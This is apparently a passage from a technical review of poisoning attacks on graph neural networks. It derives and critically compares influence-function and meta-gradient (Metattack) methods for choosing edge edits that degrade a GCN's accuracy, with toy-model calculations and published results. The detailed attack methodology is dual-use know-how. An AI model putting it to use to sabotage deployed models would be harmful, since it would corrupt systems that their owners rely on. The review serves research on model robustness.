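Basu and colleagues began with a network small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay (a ridge penalty), the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a convolutional network with 2,600 weights gave correlations between 0.38 and 0.92, depending on the test image. For a 50-layer network, the correlation was 0.22 on the test image with the highest loss.

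They measured the actual effects by continuing training from the trained weights, and found in a separate check that training from scratch gave similar correlations. Bae and colleagues got less reassuring results when they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under each kind of retraining. For a network with two hidden layers trained on a tenth of MNIST, the Pearson correlation was −0.55 when retraining from scratch and 0.22 when continuing from the trained weights. For a 20-layer network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02, respectively.

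Correlations over 20 deletions are imprecise, and deleting one random digit from thousands has so small an effect that retraining noise may obscure it. An attacker looks for edits with large effects, for which the estimates may be somewhat more reliable. In the experiment with the 2,600-weight network, Basu and colleagues found the estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

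The two studies also disagree about depth. Basu and colleagues found that estimates got worse in deeper networks, while Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship. Both found that weight decay improves the estimates. Since common graph networks have only two to four layers, the strength of weight decay and the number of weights per label probably affect their estimates more than depth does. A gray-box attacker can set both on the surrogate model, but not on the target.

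### The proximal Bregman response function

A response function gives the weights that result from a given change in the data. Retraining from scratch defines one response function, and continuing from the trained weights defines another. Bae and colleagues looked for the one that influence functions actually approximate in a neural network, and arrived at what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the deletion of an example with loss $\ell_*$, and with sums in place of their averages, it is

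$$\arg\min_\theta\; \sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta_s)\; -\; \ell_*(\theta)\; +\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. Let $h_i(\theta)$ be the network's output for example $i$, before the softmax, and $\ell_i(h)$ the loss as a function of that output. Then

$$D_i(\theta,\theta_s) = \ell_i\big(h_i(\theta)\big) - \ell_i\big(h_i(\theta_s)\big) - \nabla \ell_i\big(h_i(\theta_s)\big)^{\top}\big(h_i(\theta)-h_i(\theta_s)\big).$$

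This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, though not in a neural network's weights, so the divergence is never negative and equals zero when the output has not changed. Summed over the training data, it therefore penalizes changes in the model's predictions. It also makes $\theta_s$ a minimum by construction, wherever training stopped, which removes the effect of extra training. Bae and colleagues note that for cross-entropy this amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

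The term $-\ell_*$ cancels the deleted example's effect on the weights. The last term is the penalty that damping implies, and it keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

Bae and colleagues then split the distance between influence estimates and cold-start retraining into five parts. Three come from changing the response function: starting from trained weights, adding the proximity penalty, and replacing the training loss with the divergence. The other two are errors in approximating the PBRF, one from linearising it and one from solving the linear system inexactly. In their experiments, which ranged from regression to small language models, the first three parts accounted for most of the distance. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the PBRF was 0.98 for the network with two hidden layers and 0.81 for the 20-layer network.

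Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are better described as accurate about a different question than as fragile. This is a good defence for finding mislabelled examples in a dataset, which needs only a rough ordering around the existing model. They also list poisoning attacks as a possible use of the PBRF, but the argument is weaker there. An attacker cannot make the owner start from the attacker's weights or stay close to them, so those three differences are still errors for the attacker.

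### Adapting the response function to edges

*GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended influence functions to graph networks for a different purpose, unlearning, which removes a user's data from a trained model without retraining it. Its graph influence function (GIF) has the same form as Chen and colleagues' edge formula, except that the gradients can come from any graph network. The main derivation still assumes a strictly convex loss. Heo and colleagues treat the two formulas as one baseline, which they call GIF, and change three things about it.

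They begin by adding the propagation effect, which GIF leaves out. Let $f(\theta, A)$ be the quantity of interest, for instance the loss on a set of validation nodes. If an edge's weight varies continuously with a parameter $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}}_{\text{parameter shift}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}}\frac{dA_{uv}}{dt} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vu}}\frac{dA_{vu}}{dt}}_{\text{propagation effect}} .$$

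On Cora, Heo and colleagues found that the two effects were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so one can't substitute for the other.

To estimate the parameter shift, they define a PBRF for edge edits. Instead of deleting an example, it replaces each labelled node's loss on the old graph $A$ with its loss on the altered graph $A'$:

$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_{v\in V_L} D_v(\theta,\theta_s) + \sum_{v\in V_L}\big[\ell_v(\theta,A')-\ell_v(\theta,A)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

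Expanding each divergence gives a term $\ell_v(\theta, A)$, which the middle sum cancels. This leaves the ordinary training loss on the altered graph, a correction for the gradient that remained when training stopped, and the proximity penalty. We can therefore think of the procedure as fine-tuning on the altered graph with a penalty for moving away from the old weights.

Suppose damping of strength 1 replaces the ridge term in the one-weight model. Starting from the converged weight of $2/3$, the edge-edit PBRF gives exactly $1/2$, the same as retraining. The two agree for any SGC trained to convergence, as long as the damping equals the ridge penalty. They disagree if the damping is different or training stops early. With damping of strength 10, the weight falls by only 0.03 instead of 0.167. With damping of strength 1 but training stopped early at 0.6, it falls by 0.2.

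The remaining change concerns the Hessian. The second derivative of a node's loss with respect to the weights has two parts: the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights. Only the second can be negative. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix leaves it out:

$$G = \sum_{v\in V_L} J_v^{\top} H_v J_v + \lambda I .$$

$J_v$ contains the derivatives of node $v$'s outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_v$ is the Hessian of the node's loss with respect to those outputs. Because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, any positive $\lambda$ makes $G$ invertible. In an SGC, the outputs are linear in the weights, so the omitted part is zero and $G$ is the ordinary Hessian.

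Putting the pieces together, the estimated effect of flipping the edge between $u$ and $v$ is

$$\Delta f \approx -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} G^{-1}\sum_{k\in V_L}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_k(\theta_s,A')-\nabla_\theta\ell_k(\theta_s,A)\big] \;\pm\; \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vu}}\Big),$$

with a plus sign for an insertion and a minus sign for a deletion. Heo and colleagues find $G^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$ with the same kind of repeated update that Koh and Liang used, running it for up to 10,000 steps.

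The formula applies to both insertions and deletions. It calculates the parameter shift from the full change in the training gradient between the two graphs, but estimates the propagation effect by extrapolating a derivative at the current graph over a whole edge. Suppose that, in the one-weight model, the attacker wants to raise the loss on an unlabelled node with label 1 and the same representation as $t$, namely $1-a$. Inserting the edge raises that loss by 0.444, from 0.056 to 0.5. The derivative gives an estimate of 0.222, and the estimated parameter shift adds 0.037. An attacker could compute the propagation effect exactly with one forward pass per candidate flip, but a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every pair of nodes.

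### Tests on a four-layer GCN

Heo and colleagues tested the estimates on single-edge edits with a four-layer GCN on Cora. Besides validation loss, they predicted two properties of the node representations. One is Dirichlet energy, the average squared distance between the representations of neighbouring nodes, which is low when the network has made them too similar. The other measures how much the outputs depend on nodes four hops away, one per layer. A low value indicates over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes.

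GIF's predictions had a correlation of 0.09 with the actual change in the over-squashing measure and 0.14 with the change in Dirichlet energy. Heo and colleagues' estimates reached correlations of up to 0.95. In tests on other graphs and with two other architectures, ChebNet and the graph attention network, their correlations stayed above 0.8. When they inserted 100 edges into Cora at once, the correlation for validation loss was 0.84, lower than for smaller sets. A hundred edges is just under 2% of Cora's total, well below the 5% budget common in attacks.

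The gap between the methods is less clear than these figures suggest, because each method was compared with a different target. For GIF, the target was the effect of retraining on the altered graph from the original initial weights. For their own method, Heo and colleagues started from the trained weights and minimised the edge-edit PBRF, the function that their formula linearises. A correlation of 0.95 shows that the linearisation is good and that the propagation term belongs in the formula, but not that the estimate would predict a model trained from scratch. Bae and colleagues' results on images give reason to doubt that it would.

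GIF was also at a disadvantage on these two measures. Both depend directly on the edges, so an edit can change them even if the model's weights stay the same, and GIF leaves that change out. Its low scores therefore have at least two possible causes, the missing propagation term and the harder target. Scoring both methods against the same retrained models would separate these causes, but Heo and colleagues do not report such a test.

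Heo and colleagues' rewiring experiment comes closer to what an attacker needs. They made the edits estimated to reduce validation loss most, trained a model on the new graph, and measured test accuracy over ten runs. On Cora, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, while edits chosen with GIF left it at 80.9%. The gains on Citeseer (0.3 points) and Pubmed (0.8 points) were smaller than the variation between runs. So the estimates are somewhat informative about newly trained models, at least on Cora, though the gain is modest and the researchers used validation accuracy to decide how many edits to make.

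### What the attacks achieved

An attacker uses the same estimates to choose the edits that should raise the loss most. Heo and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the GCN and allowed both insertions and deletions. Chen and colleagues computed influence on an SGC surrogate, attacked a GCN, and allowed only deletions. The table gives the GCN's test accuracy, in per cent, after changes equal to 5% of the edges.

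| Experiment | Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heo and colleagues | None | 81.0 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| | DICE | 80.0 | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| | PRBCD | 78.7 | 66.4 | 70.9 |
| | GIF | 80.6 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| | Their influence function | 78.4 | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 81.1 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| | DICE | 80.0 | 69.8 | 79.1 |
| | Metattack | 73.3 | 65.4 | Out of memory |
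| | Influence on an SGC | 72.8 | 64.7 | 64.1 |

DICE is a simple baseline that deletes edges within classes and inserts edges between classes. PRBCD is a gradient attack that saves memory by considering a random block of candidate edges at a time. Heo and colleagues' attack beats PRBCD by 0.3 points on Cora, which is well within the variation between runs, and by a clearer margin on Citeseer. They estimated influence for only 10,000 randomly sampled candidates, a small fraction of Cora's node pairs, so a wider search might do more damage.

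More accurate estimates did not always produce a stronger attack. When Heo and colleagues chose edits to worsen over-squashing or Dirichlet energy, accuracy on Cora fell only to 80.6% and 80.8%, even though they could predict both properties well. Of their attacks, only the one on validation loss was competitive.

It is unclear whether this experiment involved poisoning. Heo and colleagues state that they retrained the models in the rewiring experiment, but they do not say whether they did so for the attack. If they kept the trained weights, the whole loss of accuracy came from the propagation effect. GIF estimates only the parameter shift, so it would have ranked edits by a shift that never occurred. This would explain GIF's near-total failure just as well as inaccurate estimates would.

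In a separate attack on the SGC, Chen and colleagues removed up to 100 edges and say they retrained after each removal. They do not say explicitly whether they retrained the GCN, but the results suggest that they did. Deleting 1% of Pubmed's edges (443 edges) lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%, and so few deletions could hardly have changed so many predictions through the propagation effect alone.

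Part of this damage may come from isolating labelled nodes. Pubmed has 60 labelled nodes and an average degree of 4.5, so only about 270 edges touch a labelled node. A ranking by parameter shift will tend to favour these edges, and a budget of 443 deletions is enough to remove them all. Zügner and Günnemann forbid edits that isolate a node, but Chen and colleagues mention no such rule.

Their comparison with Metattack needs similar care, because they restricted every attack to deletions to keep the edits alike. This suits a method designed to rank existing edges, but Metattack mainly inserts edges when it can. Heo and colleagues found that inserting an edge between nodes of different classes harmed a GCN more, on average, than inserting one within a class, and a deletion-only attack can't make such insertions. Even so, the influence attack's margin at 5% is only 0.5 points on Cora and 0.7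 on Citeseer, with no measure of variation between runs. At 1% on Cora it is wider, 77.3% against 79.6%. The experiment supports the claim that influence is a good way to choose deletions, but neither paper compares an influence attack with an unrestricted Metattack.

The influence attackers also had more labels than a gray-box attacker is usually assumed to have. Both papers rank edits by their effect on the validation loss, which requires the true labels of the validation nodes. The standard splits contain 500 validation nodes, several times the number of labelled training nodes. An attacker without these labels would have to use predicted ones, as Zügner and Günnemann did, and neither paper tests how much that would weaken the attack.

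Chen and colleagues also removed labelled nodes, again chosen by their influence on an SGC. Removing 10% lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.1% to 59.8%, averaged over 25 runs, while removing random nodes lowered it only to 80.3%. On Pubmed, accuracy was 77.2% after the same attack and 79.6% after random removal. Deleting a node removes its label as well as its edges, so these results are weak evidence about edge flips, but they show that influence computed on an SGC can identify training data that matter to a GCN.

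Two attacks used nearly the same formula with very different results. Heo and colleagues computed GIF on the four-layer GCN they were attacking and lowered its accuracy on Cora by 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues computed their version on an SGC instead of the GCN they were attacking, and lowered the GCN's accuracy by 8.3 points. Differences in the permitted edits, and possibly in retraining, could account for much of this gap. We would also expect such a gap if accurate estimates on a simpler model helped an attacker more than poor estimates on the model under attack.

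## How does a meta-gradient differentiate through training?

Influence functions describe small changes to a trained model's parameters, but the owner of the altered graph will train a new model from scratch. To compute a meta-gradient, the attacker trains a surrogate model for a fixed number of steps and differentiates through that training run. Metattack, the untargeted 2019 attack whose results appeared in the first section, works this way.

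### The graph as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a ridge penalty. One way to tune it is to differentiate the trained model's loss with respect to it and move it in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers in meta-learning, the study of how to improve the learning process, use the same kind of derivative to find initial weights from which a model adapts quickly to new tasks.

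Zügner and Günnemann used this procedure to attack the model, treating the adjacency matrix $A$ as the hyperparameter, which the attacker changes to raise the loss. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already used meta-gradients to poison simple linear classifiers in 2017, but had little success against deep networks. Researchers have since applied the method to other graph tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), for example, uses it to attack models that predict which nodes are connected.

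Entries of $A$ are 0 or 1, so strictly speaking the loss has no derivative with respect to them. Zügner and Günnemann ignore this restriction while computing the gradient and let the entries take any real value. The formula for $\hat A$ still makes sense for an edge of weight 0.01 if degrees are sums of edge weights, and the loss after training is then a smooth function of every entry.

### Deriving the recursion

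Suppose the attacker trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

Let $D_t$ be the derivative of the weights $\theta_t$ with respect to the entry $A_{uv}$. (In an undirected graph, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ move together, and the derivative covers both.) The entry affects the right-hand side directly, because the training gradient depends on the graph, and also through $\theta_t$, because all the earlier steps depended on the graph too. Differentiating both sides gives

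$$D_{t+1} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,D_t - \alpha\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial A_{uv}}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_t$, and $m_t$ is the change in the training gradient with the weights held fixed. The recursion starts from $D_0 = 0$, since the initial weights do not depend on the graph.

Each step therefore adds a new disturbance, $-\alpha m_t$, to what remains of the old ones. If the learning rate is small enough, the factor $I - \alpha H_t$ shrinks the accumulated shift in directions where the loss curves upward, so further training partly corrects earlier disturbances.

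After $T$ steps, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta_T, A)}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}^{\top} D_T.$$

The first term is the propagation effect and the second is the parameter shift, both as rates of change. The meta-gradient already includes the propagation effect, which Heo and colleagues had to add separately when they used influence functions.

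The one-weight model shows how the recursion behaves. Its training gradient is $w\,(2 + (1-a)^2) - (2-a)$, where $a$ is the entry for the candidate edge. At $a = 0$ the Hessian is 3 and $m_t = 1 - 2w_t$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the two updates are

$$w_{t+1} = 0.7\,w_t + 0.2, \qquad D_{t+1} = 0.7\,D_t - 0.1\,(1 - 2w_t).$$

| Steps | Weight $w_t$ | Derivative $D_t$ |
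|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.340 | −0.130 |
| 5 | 0.555 | −0.068 |
| 7 | 0.612 | −0.008 |
| 8 | 0.628 | +0.017 |
| 20 | 0.666 | +0.108 |
| Limit | 2/3 | +1/9 |

The derivative changes sign during training. Node $t$ pushes the weight upward by an amount proportional to $z(1 - wz)$, where $z = 1 - a$. Slightly reducing $z$ from 1 weakens this push while $w$ is below $\tfrac12$ and strengthens it once $w$ is above $\tfrac12$. The weight passes $\tfrac12$ at the fourth step, but later steps don't fully offset the negative shift from the early ones until the eighth. An attacker who unrolled five steps would therefore get the opposite sign for this edge's effect on the weight from one who unrolled twenty.

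### One backward pass for every pair of nodes

Running the recursion forwards would require a separate $D_t$ for every candidate. Cora-ML has 2,879 features and seven classes, so an SGC without bias terms has 20,153 weights. With 3.9 million candidate node pairs, each step would involve about 80 billion derivatives.

Working backwards avoids this. The attacker starts from the gradient of the attack loss at the end of training, $p_T = \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta_T, A)$, and computes

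$$p_t = (I - \alpha H_t)\,p_{t+1}$$

for each earlier step. The vector $p_t$ gives the sensitivity of the final attack loss to a small change in the weights at step $t$. The meta-gradient is then

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} - \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_{t+1}^{\top}\, m_t.$$

Only $m_t$ and the first term depend on the pair $(u,v)$. One backward pass through the training run is therefore enough for every candidate, just as a single linear solve is for influence functions. Each step needs only Hessian-vector products, so the attacker never forms a Hessian.

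*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) points out that the forward recursion can run alongside training, but the backward recursion cannot start until training has finished, so it requires storing the intermediate weights in memory.

### Metattack step by step

The full attack uses an SGC as the surrogate and proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and predicts the classes of the unlabelled nodes. These predictions stay fixed for the rest of the attack.
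2. The attacker draws new random weights and trains the surrogate on the current graph for $T$ steps, using only the known labels. Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum.
3. A backward pass through those steps gives the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Each pair receives the score $S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\,\dfrac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA_{uv}}$.
5. The attacker flips the pair with the highest score among those that satisfy the constraints, and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

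The factor $1 - 2A_{uv}$ is $+1$ for a missing edge and $-1$ for an existing one. An insertion raises the entry and a deletion lowers it, so with this sign the score always estimates how much the flip would increase the attack loss. (Zügner and Günnemann define the attack loss with a minus sign and minimise it. The highest score is the right choice only without that minus sign, which is how they write the algorithm itself.)

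Meta-Self is named for its attack loss, which uses the surrogate's own predicted labels. Meta-Train uses the training loss as the attack loss, so it doesn't need those predictions.

The attacker flips one node pair at a time, which keeps $A$ sparse and its entries at 0 or 1. An ordinary gradient step would change every entry slightly, producing a dense matrix of fractional edges. Because the attacker retrains after each flip, later scores reflect the earlier flips, unlike a sum of influence estimates computed on the clean graph.

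Retraining does not make the scores exact or remove the weakness of greedy search. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Metattack on Citeseer, allowing it to change binary node features as well as edges and to take whichever change had the higher score. At a budget of 10%, the GCN's misclassification rate was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when the attack could change only edges. The difference is within the uncertainty, but the additional choices clearly didn't help. Zügner and Günnemann attribute this to the budget, which counts both kinds of change equally although they expect an edge change to have more effect. But a greedy attacker with reliable scores would not have chosen the weaker feature changes.

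On Cora-ML, about 81% of the flips that Meta-Self chose were insertions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. Such edges make neighbours less alike, which undermines the averaging that a GCN relies on. DICE uses the true labels of all nodes to insert only edges of this kind, yet it does much less damage, so it must also matter which nodes the new edges connect. Zügner and Günnemann compared path lengths, degrees and the number of shortest paths through each edge, and found only a slight preference for low-degree nodes that were far apart.

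### Unrolling until training converges

If training reaches a minimum, the attacker can compute the derivative of the weights without the training history. The training gradient is zero at the minimum $\theta^*(A)$ whatever the graph, so its total derivative with respect to $A_{uv}$ is also zero:

$$H D^* + m = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D^* = -H^{-1} m.$$

This is implicit differentiation. The influence function for an edge has the same form, except that it replaces the derivative $m$ with the full change in the training gradient from adding or removing the edge.

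The recursion leads to the same result. Once the weights have converged, $H_t$ and $m_t$ are constant, so any fixed point of $D_t$ must satisfy $D = (I - \alpha H)D - \alpha m$, or $HD = -m$. In the toy model, $H = 3$ and $m = 1 - \tfrac43 = -\tfrac13$, so $D^* = \tfrac19$, the limit in the table.

The backward pass converges to a familiar quantity too. With a constant Hessian, the vectors $p_t$ add up to

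$$\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^k\,\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}},$$

which is the vector $s$ that an influence attacker computes. Koh and Liang's repeated update builds the same sum, with the learning rate absorbed into the scale of the loss and randomly drawn examples in place of the full training set. For infinitesimal changes in a convex model with a single minimum, then, the two methods differ only in how they carry out the calculation.

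The influence function and the meta-gradient can still give different results for a whole edge. In the toy model, the true change was $-1/6$ and the influence function estimated $-1/9$. The meta-gradient's derivative is $+1/9$, which has the wrong sign because an edge is discrete. The next section covers this problem.

Mehmood and colleagues prove convergence to the implicit derivative for any training procedure in which each step is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor $\rho < 1$. Gradient descent on an SGC with a ridge penalty meets this condition if the learning rate is small enough. They also require that the derivatives of a step do not vary too sharply with the weights. Their bound on the error after $t$ steps is

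$$\lVert D_t - D^*\rVert \;\le\; \rho^t\,\lVert D_0 - D^*\rVert + t\,\rho^{t-1}\,\Gamma\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the derivatives of a training step depend on the current weights. The factor $t$ means that the error can grow before it shrinks. In the toy model, where $\rho = 0.7$ and $\Gamma = 0.2$, the bound holds with equality. The error in the derivative rises from 0.111 to 0.241 in two steps and only falls below its initial value at step eight, even though the weight itself gets closer to its minimum at every step.

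*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) gave this behaviour its name and showed that, for quadratic losses, a large learning rate can make the derivative converge quickly in the long run but lengthens the initial phase in which its error may grow. The toy model with a learning rate of $1/3$ is an extreme example. Gradient descent reaches the minimum at $2/3$ in a single step, but the derivative after that step is $-1/3$. A second step leaves the weight unchanged and corrects the derivative to $+1/9$. The learning rate is exactly right for a curvature of 3, but changing $a$ also changes the curvature, and one step from zero cannot reflect that.

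Scieur and colleagues also found that a smaller learning rate can prevent the initial growth, but their guarantee assumes that the training gradient at the initial weights does not depend on the quantity being varied. That assumption fails in the toy model and will generally fail for a graph, because the edges affect the representations from the first step.

Mehmood and colleagues propose leaving the early training steps out of the derivative, which reduces both the error and the memory needed. Starting each training run from the previous solution has a similar effect. If the toy model starts at $w = 2/3$, for example, the derivative is $+0.033$ after one step and rises steadily towards $1/9$.

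These remedies are for computing the derivative of the converged solution, which a poisoning attacker may not want. If the owner stops training early, the derivative of a training run of similar length is more relevant than the derivative at convergence, even if the two have opposite signs. A gray-box attacker would have difficulty matching the owner's run, because the owner chooses the learning rate and the number of steps.

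The unrolled and implicit derivatives can also disagree at convergence if the loss has no unique minimum. Consider again the model with two weights, no ridge penalty and one labelled node with representation $(1,1)$ and label 1, and suppose that an edge entry $a$ changes the representation to $(1, 1-a)$. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$, unrolled to convergence, gives derivatives of $\tfrac12$ and 0 for the two weights. The Hessian has no inverse, so implicit differentiation needs damping, and its derivatives approach $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ as the damping approaches zero. Both weight changes keep the labelled node perfectly fitted to first order, but only the unrolled derivative describes how the weights change in a model trained from $(0,0)$.

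Metattack's surrogate is closer to this case than to the toy model with one weight. On Cora-ML it has 20,153 weights and 281 labelled nodes, and Zügner and Günnemann describe no ridge penalty. Unrolling therefore has an advantage, because it follows training from a cold start and does not require an invertible Hessian. But the derivative depends on the random initial weights the attacker drew, and the owner will draw different ones.

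### What the cheaper versions leave out

The simplest shortcut is to drop $D_T$. This first-order version comes from meta-learning and keeps only $\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial A_{uv}$ at the trained weights, so it estimates the propagation effect and ignores the parameter shift. The attacker still retrains the surrogate after each flip but chooses the next flip as though it would not change the weights.

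A second shortcut adds up such gradients over the whole training run:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \mathcal L(\tilde\theta_t, A)}{\partial A_{uv}},$$

where the tilde indicates that the attacker treats the weights at each step as constants. The sum also lacks the derivative of the weights, but it includes gradients from models at every stage of training. An edge scores highly if it tends to raise the loss throughout the run and not just at the end. Zügner and Günnemann adapted the idea from a meta-learning heuristic and admit that it has no direct connection to the formula for the meta-gradient. It needs no second derivatives, and the attacker can discard each set of weights after use.

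The loss in the sum can be the training loss (A-Meta-Train), the loss on predicted labels (A-Meta-Self) or an equal mixture of the two (A-Meta-Both). The table gives the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN trained on the graph altered with a 5% budget.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
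| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

On Cora-ML, the first-order attack raises the misclassification rate by only 0.6 points, less than DICE, which requires no gradients. Meta-Self raises it by 7.9 points with the same budget and surrogate. This is strong evidence that the parameter shift matters to an untargeted poisoning attack.

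The summed versions do much better than the first-order one on Cora-ML, although they don't differentiate the weights either. For the training loss, this is partly because training minimises that loss, so its gradient with respect to the weights approaches zero, and the term $\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}^{\top}D_T$ disappears however large the parameter shift is. In the toy model, this term adds 0.127 to a direct effect of 0.224 on the training loss after two steps, and nothing at convergence. A-Meta-Train therefore leaves out little from the late stages of training. The term does not disappear for the loss on predicted labels, because training does not minimise that loss.

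The results fit this explanation only loosely. A-Meta-Train is level with Meta-Train on Cora-ML at a 5% budget, slightly ahead on Citeseer and behind on PolBlogs. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, A-Meta-Train, whose gradient takes less compute, reaches only 28.1%, compared with 37.3% for Meta-Train.

Differences of one or two percentage points between versions of the attack may mean little. Zügner and Günnemann report two misclassification rates for A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML at the same budget, 22.5% (±0.6) and 20.7% (±0.4). The 95% intervals cover repeated training of the target model and five splits of the data, but they do not overlap, which suggests that the outcome also varies between runs of the attack itself.

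Unrolling fewer steps also saves time. Zügner and Günnemann write that cutting $T$ from 100 to 10 can significantly hurt the attack, but their results for the GCN are mixed. For Meta-Self, the misclassification rate falls from 34.6% to 29.9% on Citeseer and from 22.5% to 17.4% on PolBlogs. On Cora-ML it rises from 24.5% to 29.7%, which means the attack is stronger. A-Meta-Both is also stronger with ten steps on Cora-ML (21.6%) and Citeseer (31.6%), but weaker on PolBlogs (17.8%).

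One possible reason, based on the toy model, is that the derivative depends on the length of the run and can change sign, so a longer run need not rank whole edges better. Zügner and Günnemann do not explain the Cora-ML result, and an attacker who can't test against the target has no obvious way to choose $T$.

### Time, memory and the limit of 20,000 nodes

For each flip, Metattack needs time proportional to $TN^2$ and memory proportional to $N^2 + T|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. If a training run and its backward pass together take ten seconds, the 399 flips in a 5% budget on Cora-ML take just over an hour, compared with close to 50 years for exhaustive retraining.

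The $N^2$ term remains because the attacker computes a derivative for every pair of nodes, connected or not. On Cora-ML, there are 7.9 million of these derivatives, and storing the weights of 100 training steps adds about two million numbers. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes, and therefore 389 million derivatives, but only 500 features and three classes. By this count, discarding the stored weights would save almost nothing on Pubmed. Automatic differentiation software also keeps intermediate results from each step, however, and compared with the weights, these probably account for much more of the saving that Zügner and Günnemann attribute to the summed versions.

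"Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning" puts the limit of its attacks at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. At that size, a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes takes 1.6 gigabytes in single precision, and a backward pass may need several. At 100,000 nodes, each matrix takes 40 gigabytes. For Pubmed, which is close to the limit, the paper reports results for only one of its attacks, A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps. This attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%.

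The memory limit comes from scoring every node pair, even though most pairs are poor candidates. Zügner and Günnemann suggested filtering out the poor candidates before computing any gradients, but left this to future work. PRBCD saves memory in a related way, by considering only a random block of candidates at a time.

Attacking only part of the graph also reduces the computation. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph containing 30% of the nodes, including all the labelled ones, and then copied the flips into the full graph. The subgraph has about 9% as many node pairs. At a budget of 10%, the attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML to 21.2%, well below the 34.5% that Meta-Self reached with the full graph. On Citeseer the rate was 28.7%, about the same as on the clean graph, although the summed version reached 30.9%.

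### Poisoned weights on a clean graph

Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges (about 1,995 flips) in an experiment that shows where the damage comes from. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of weights on both graphs.

| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tested on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Tested on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

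Changing only the graph lowers accuracy by two percentage points, changing only the weights lowers it by 33, and changing both lowers it by 36. The change in weights therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of the loss. Weights learned from the poisoned graph perform badly even on the original citations, so an owner who discovered the attack and restored the edges would still have to retrain the model.

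This agrees with the failure of the first-order attack, which selects only flips that do harm through propagation. It does not necessarily conflict with Heo and colleagues' finding that the two effects were similar in size on Cora, because they measured single-edge edits, while Metattack selects flips for their effect after training. A strong attack through the weights does not show that propagation is generally weak.

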